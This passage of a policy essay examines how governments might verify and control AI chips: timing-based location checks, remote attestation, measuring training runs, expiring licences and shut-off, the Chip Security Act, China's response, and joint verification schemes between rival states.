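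Safety is a good reason to record what an AI system did and to let overseers examine those records in bulk, but a much weaker reason to attach a name to every entry or keep every instruction for years. A company that holds these fuller records cannot limit their use to safety, because it has to answer court orders and the records can be stolen. The Salt Typhoon hackers stole information that American carriers held because of such orders.

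## Standards for checking and controlling AI chips

Besides logs of what AI systems did, governments want to check where AI chips are, who is using them, and how large a training run is. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than copies of software. Location matters most for American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The size of training runs would matter more in an international agreement to limit AI development.

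### How a reply time limits a chip's location

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a location check that uses "landmark" servers in data centres around the world. A server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. GPS is less suitable because it is easy to fake and its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls. The chip also has to prove its identity, which it can do by signing a random number from the server with a private key stored inside it.

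The signal travels to the chip and back, so the chip's greatest possible distance is half the reply time multiplied by the signal's speed. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. Radio and satellite signals travel at close to the vacuum speed, so a cautious inspector would use the higher speed.

| Reply time | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance by the fastest link |
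|---|---|---|
| 0.3 milliseconds | 30 km | 45 km |
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km |
| 13 milliseconds | 1,300 km | 1,950 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If the landmark server is in Singapore, a chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, would need at least about 13 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a reply in 8 milliseconds rules out China. A reply in 25 milliseconds proves little, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and the chip may be in Malaysia on a slow connection.

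The location check is much too coarse to identify a building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back by fibre, so that accuracy would require a nearby landmark and a very direct connection.

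The check depends on the chip's key staying inside the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, warns that someone with physical access might extract it. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could then answer the check while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline. The missing reply may arouse suspicion, but someone would have to visit the site to learn more.

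For these reasons CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends combining timing checks with physical inspections. It predicts that the system will produce useful leads at a feasible cost, but warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. To avoid conflicts of interest, it also recommends that the servers be run by a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency.

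Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, already has a similar tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool uses data from servers and communication delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced, without giving a start date, that it would require the tool at "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. The company said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips and would let customers verify them for BIS audits.

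### Remote attestation

A chip that answers from the right country may still be running software that its maker never approved. Remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed report of its hardware and software, is a way to check this. The IETF described the general method in January 2023 in RFC 9334, an informational document that covers any kind of device. In a typical arrangement:

1. As the device starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it.
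2. Someone who wants to check the device sends it a random number. The device signs the number together with the hashes, using its private key. The random number shows that the report is new.
3. A "verifier" checks the signature, relying on the manufacturer's statement that the key belongs to a genuine device. It then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.
4. A "relying party", such as a regulator or customer, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the device.

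RFC 9334 describes two ways to deliver the result of a check on a device. In the "passport" model, the device gets the result from the verifier and shows it to any party that asks. In the "background check" model, the party that asked sends the device's report to the verifier, which may then learn who is dealing with the device. The document warns that these reports can reveal a great deal about a device and possibly about its users.

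Attestation shows which program a chip is running but reveals little about what the program is for. The same approved software could train a translation model or one that designs weapons. Attackers can also steal the keys used for attestation. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted these keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack undermined a protection for Nvidia's chips as well, because that protection depends on those processors.

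The manufacturer has considerable power because everyone relies on its statements about the keys. If it kept copies of the keys, or a government forced it to sign false statements, someone could forge a report from any chip. Whoever maintains the list of approved values has a different kind of power, because relying parties may refuse to deal with a device that runs anything else.

### Measuring a training run and reporting its user

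An inspector can find the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of time they are busy and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and are busy 40 per cent of the time do about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which can bring extra duties.

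A regulator could ask developers or cloud companies to report these figures, or each chip could keep a signed count of its operations. Reports by companies need no special keys, but they are only as reliable as the companies. A signed count is harder to falsify unless someone extracts the chip's key. A developer could evade both methods by splitting a run between several cloud companies or renting through front companies. A count also doesn't distinguish training a model from using it to answer customers' questions.

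To tell the difference, an inspector would need to see some of the work itself, such as the traffic between chips. The recorded user of most data centres would be a company, but its chips might be processing messages from millions of people, and a poorly designed check could expose them. A register of who rents which chips would also attract hackers, as the records of wiretap requests did in the Salt Typhoon intrusions.

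Location checks do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that are legally in Malaysia. American rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide, rely on cloud companies to know who their customers are.

### Licences that expire and remote shut-off

A chip could also require a licence that expires. It would count time or operations and stop working at a set limit unless the owner loaded a new licence. The issuer would sign each licence with a private key, and the chip would check the signature with the matching public key. The chip would not need a constant internet connection, since the owner could load the licence from a file. A smuggler could not avoid the limit by keeping the chip offline, but could reset the counter if a flaw in the chip's built-in software allowed it. A thief who stole the issuer's private key could license any number of chips. If the issuer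 closed down or refused renewals for political reasons, lawful data centres could stop working.

A remote shut-off instead uses a command, which whoever holds the signing key can send after another check has found a problem. It would work badly against smugglers, who could block the connection, and much better against law-abiding owners who stay online. An intruder who obtained the key might disable many data centres at once. As with the New IP shut-off command, much depends on whether anyone in the chip's own country could refuse it.

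IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an influential 2024 report, suggested that regulators might remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places once the hardware allowed it. Buyers therefore have some basis for worrying that a tracking requirement could grow into a control requirement.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, had told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting (Reuters, *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling*). The early bill did not require a way to block unlicensed chips, but it directed the government to assess stronger functions, including checks on a chip's work, reduced performance and a kill switch (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Congress Proposed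 Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*).

The bill later became milder. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version offered for the House defence bill in June 2026, would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms for exported data centre chips. These could be periodic on-site audits, periodic statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, timing checks through landmark servers, or another method that Commerce finds reliable. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

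The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill and argues that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but this overstates the text. Under the June version, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that limits where a chip works. Commerce would keep its other export powers, and the text does not bar it from using them to impose such a requirement. Commerce would also have to study further ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips.

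Critics have objected to tracking AI chips on grounds of cost, principle, feasibility and security. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking will not work at scale because chips sit inside servers within complicated, often opaque systems. Nvidia's own announcement has weakened the feasibility argument. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster had also said Nvidia staff told him privately the measures were possible. The security objection is stronger, since any function that reports on a chip gives attackers another thing to exploit.

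Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill makes inspections optional and periodic instead of random. An owner who knows the date can move chips back before the inspector arrives. Random visits would be a sensible correction and would not require adding anything to the chip.

In November 2026 the bill was one of three chip measures Congress was considering for the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The final text was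 not yet public, and Congress had not passed it. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips and a check before a chip could connect.

### China's summons of Nvidia

China has treated tracking as a security threat. At the end of July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a reduced-performance chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and "remotely shut down the technology".

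The regulator did not publish evidence of a hidden function in the H20. It may have relied on statements by supporters of the American bill, such as Foster's remark that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia answered with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In a blog post that August, its chief security officer argued that kill switches would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

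According to Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*, Reuters reported a few days later that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. The authorities were investigating smuggling, and such trackers do not change how a chip works, but a Chinese buyer who had read about Dual EC had little reason to find this reassuring.

Nvidia's November 2026 requirement is compatible with its slogan against backdoors if Fleet Intelligence does what the company says, because the tool is public, unlike a backdoor. The requirement also responds to a real problem. CSET considers it indisputable that chips are reaching China without authorisation, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smuggling happens. Still, the American government and an American company would control most of the information,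 so the tool cannot reassure China about American behaviour.

### Proposals for checks between rival states

In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Governments can warn each other about incidents without access to each other's data centres, but they would need some access, or very good intelligence, to verify a promise to limit training runs.

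*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches to verifying such agreements. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that distrusted one approach could use another. Baker and colleagues also call for protection against abuse and acknowledge that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies.

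*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes adding a small processor to monitor each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could confirm, for instance, that a training run stayed under an agreed limit, without revealing the model or its data. The design would be fully open source so that anyone could examine it. Updates would let governments adapt the rules to new methods, but control of those updates would be as sensitive as control of the original design.

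Nuclear disarmament offers a precedent for joint inspection. From 2007 Britain and Norway worked on a way to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead without revealing the warhead's secret design. They built an "information barrier", a radiation detector that shows only a green or red light. An inspector who distrusts such a device can ask for several identical copies, then choose one at random for the check and another to take apart. The host does not know in advance which copies will be chosen, so tampering with any of them risks exposure.

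An AI version might use a device that monitors the cables between chips and records hashes of the traffic. The developer would later repeat a randomly chosen part of the training on a computer that both sides had examined. That computer would report only whether the result matched the recorded hashes. Both states could build the monitoring device from simple, older components, which are far easier to inspect than an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors.

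This would cover only data centres that a state had declared. Finding hidden ones would require other evidence, such as electricity use, satellite images or whistleblower reports. Developers would also have to make their training repeatable, which is difficult because small timing differences can change the results of large calculations.

### Which standards body could do the work

The IETF already has a framework for attestation, so it would be a natural place to standardize message formats. It would probably resist a standard for shutting down other people's machines, given its refusal to design for wiretapping. Supporters of such a standard could reply that tracking a chip is different from tracking a person.

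ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI and another on security techniques, which rejected the NSA's ciphers. Either committee could approve a text over the objection of the United States or China, but a check that one of them rejected would be of little use between them. The ITU would give governments the most direct control, but it is the least likely choice for Washington because of China's influence there and American distrust of its procedures.

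The international standard for the Trusted Platform Module 2.0 is an encouraging precedent for attestation. The module is a security chip that computers use to hold keys and record which software they started. ISO and IEC published the industry's specification for it in 2015. The specification allows a choice of encryption methods, including China's own, so countries that distrusted each other's ciphers could use the same design. An AI chip standard could offer a similar choice, though each side would still need to inspect the other's hardware.

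A standards committee could settle the signals, formats and tests, but governments would have to negotiate who may enter a data centre, what happens after a failed check and who operates the servers. These negotiations would be needed, and might create a new inspection agency, because China would be unlikely to accept CSET's plan for an operator certified by an American agency. Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei would also have to build the standard into their chips.

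### Whether rivals can agree on a useful check

Rivals have a strong incentive to search each other's proposals for hidden functions. Trust between American agencies helped Dual EC survive, while ISO and IEC delegates examined Simon and Speck much more closely because they distrusted the NSA. If American and Chinese engineers both had to approve a monitoring device, either side could insist on knowing the origin of every number in it. Neither government would want a weakness that the other might find and use. The engineers could also publish the design so that cryptographers elsewhere could look for faults both teams had missed.

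There is also a strong case that such agreement would ruin the check. Each side would remove anything that exposed its own laboratories, and the functions that catch cheating are often the ones that expose the most. Counting the chips in a declared building reveals little but misses a secret training run. Examining the work done on the chips might catch the run, but it might also give a rival valuable research. Negotiators could end up with a text so vague that everyone could claim to conform. A dispute as long as the one over Simon and Speck would probably outlast several generations of Nvidia chips. An open design would also show cheaters exactly which safeguards they had to defeat.

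The secrecy problem looks easier to solve than the speed problem, because information barriers let an inspector learn one agreed fact and nothing more. But governments would need to start building prototypes and testing them against attacks well before they signed an agreement. They would probably make the most progress with simple external devices and random visits. They are much less likely to agree on remote shut-off, since neither government would let the other hold a key that could stop its data centres, and a command that needed both governments' signatures would fail whenever one objected.

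Even after the committee approved a design, a manufacturer could add a hidden function to the chips it ships, or in a software update years later. An agreement would therefore also have to let both sides take apart randomly chosen chips and examine each update before it is installed.
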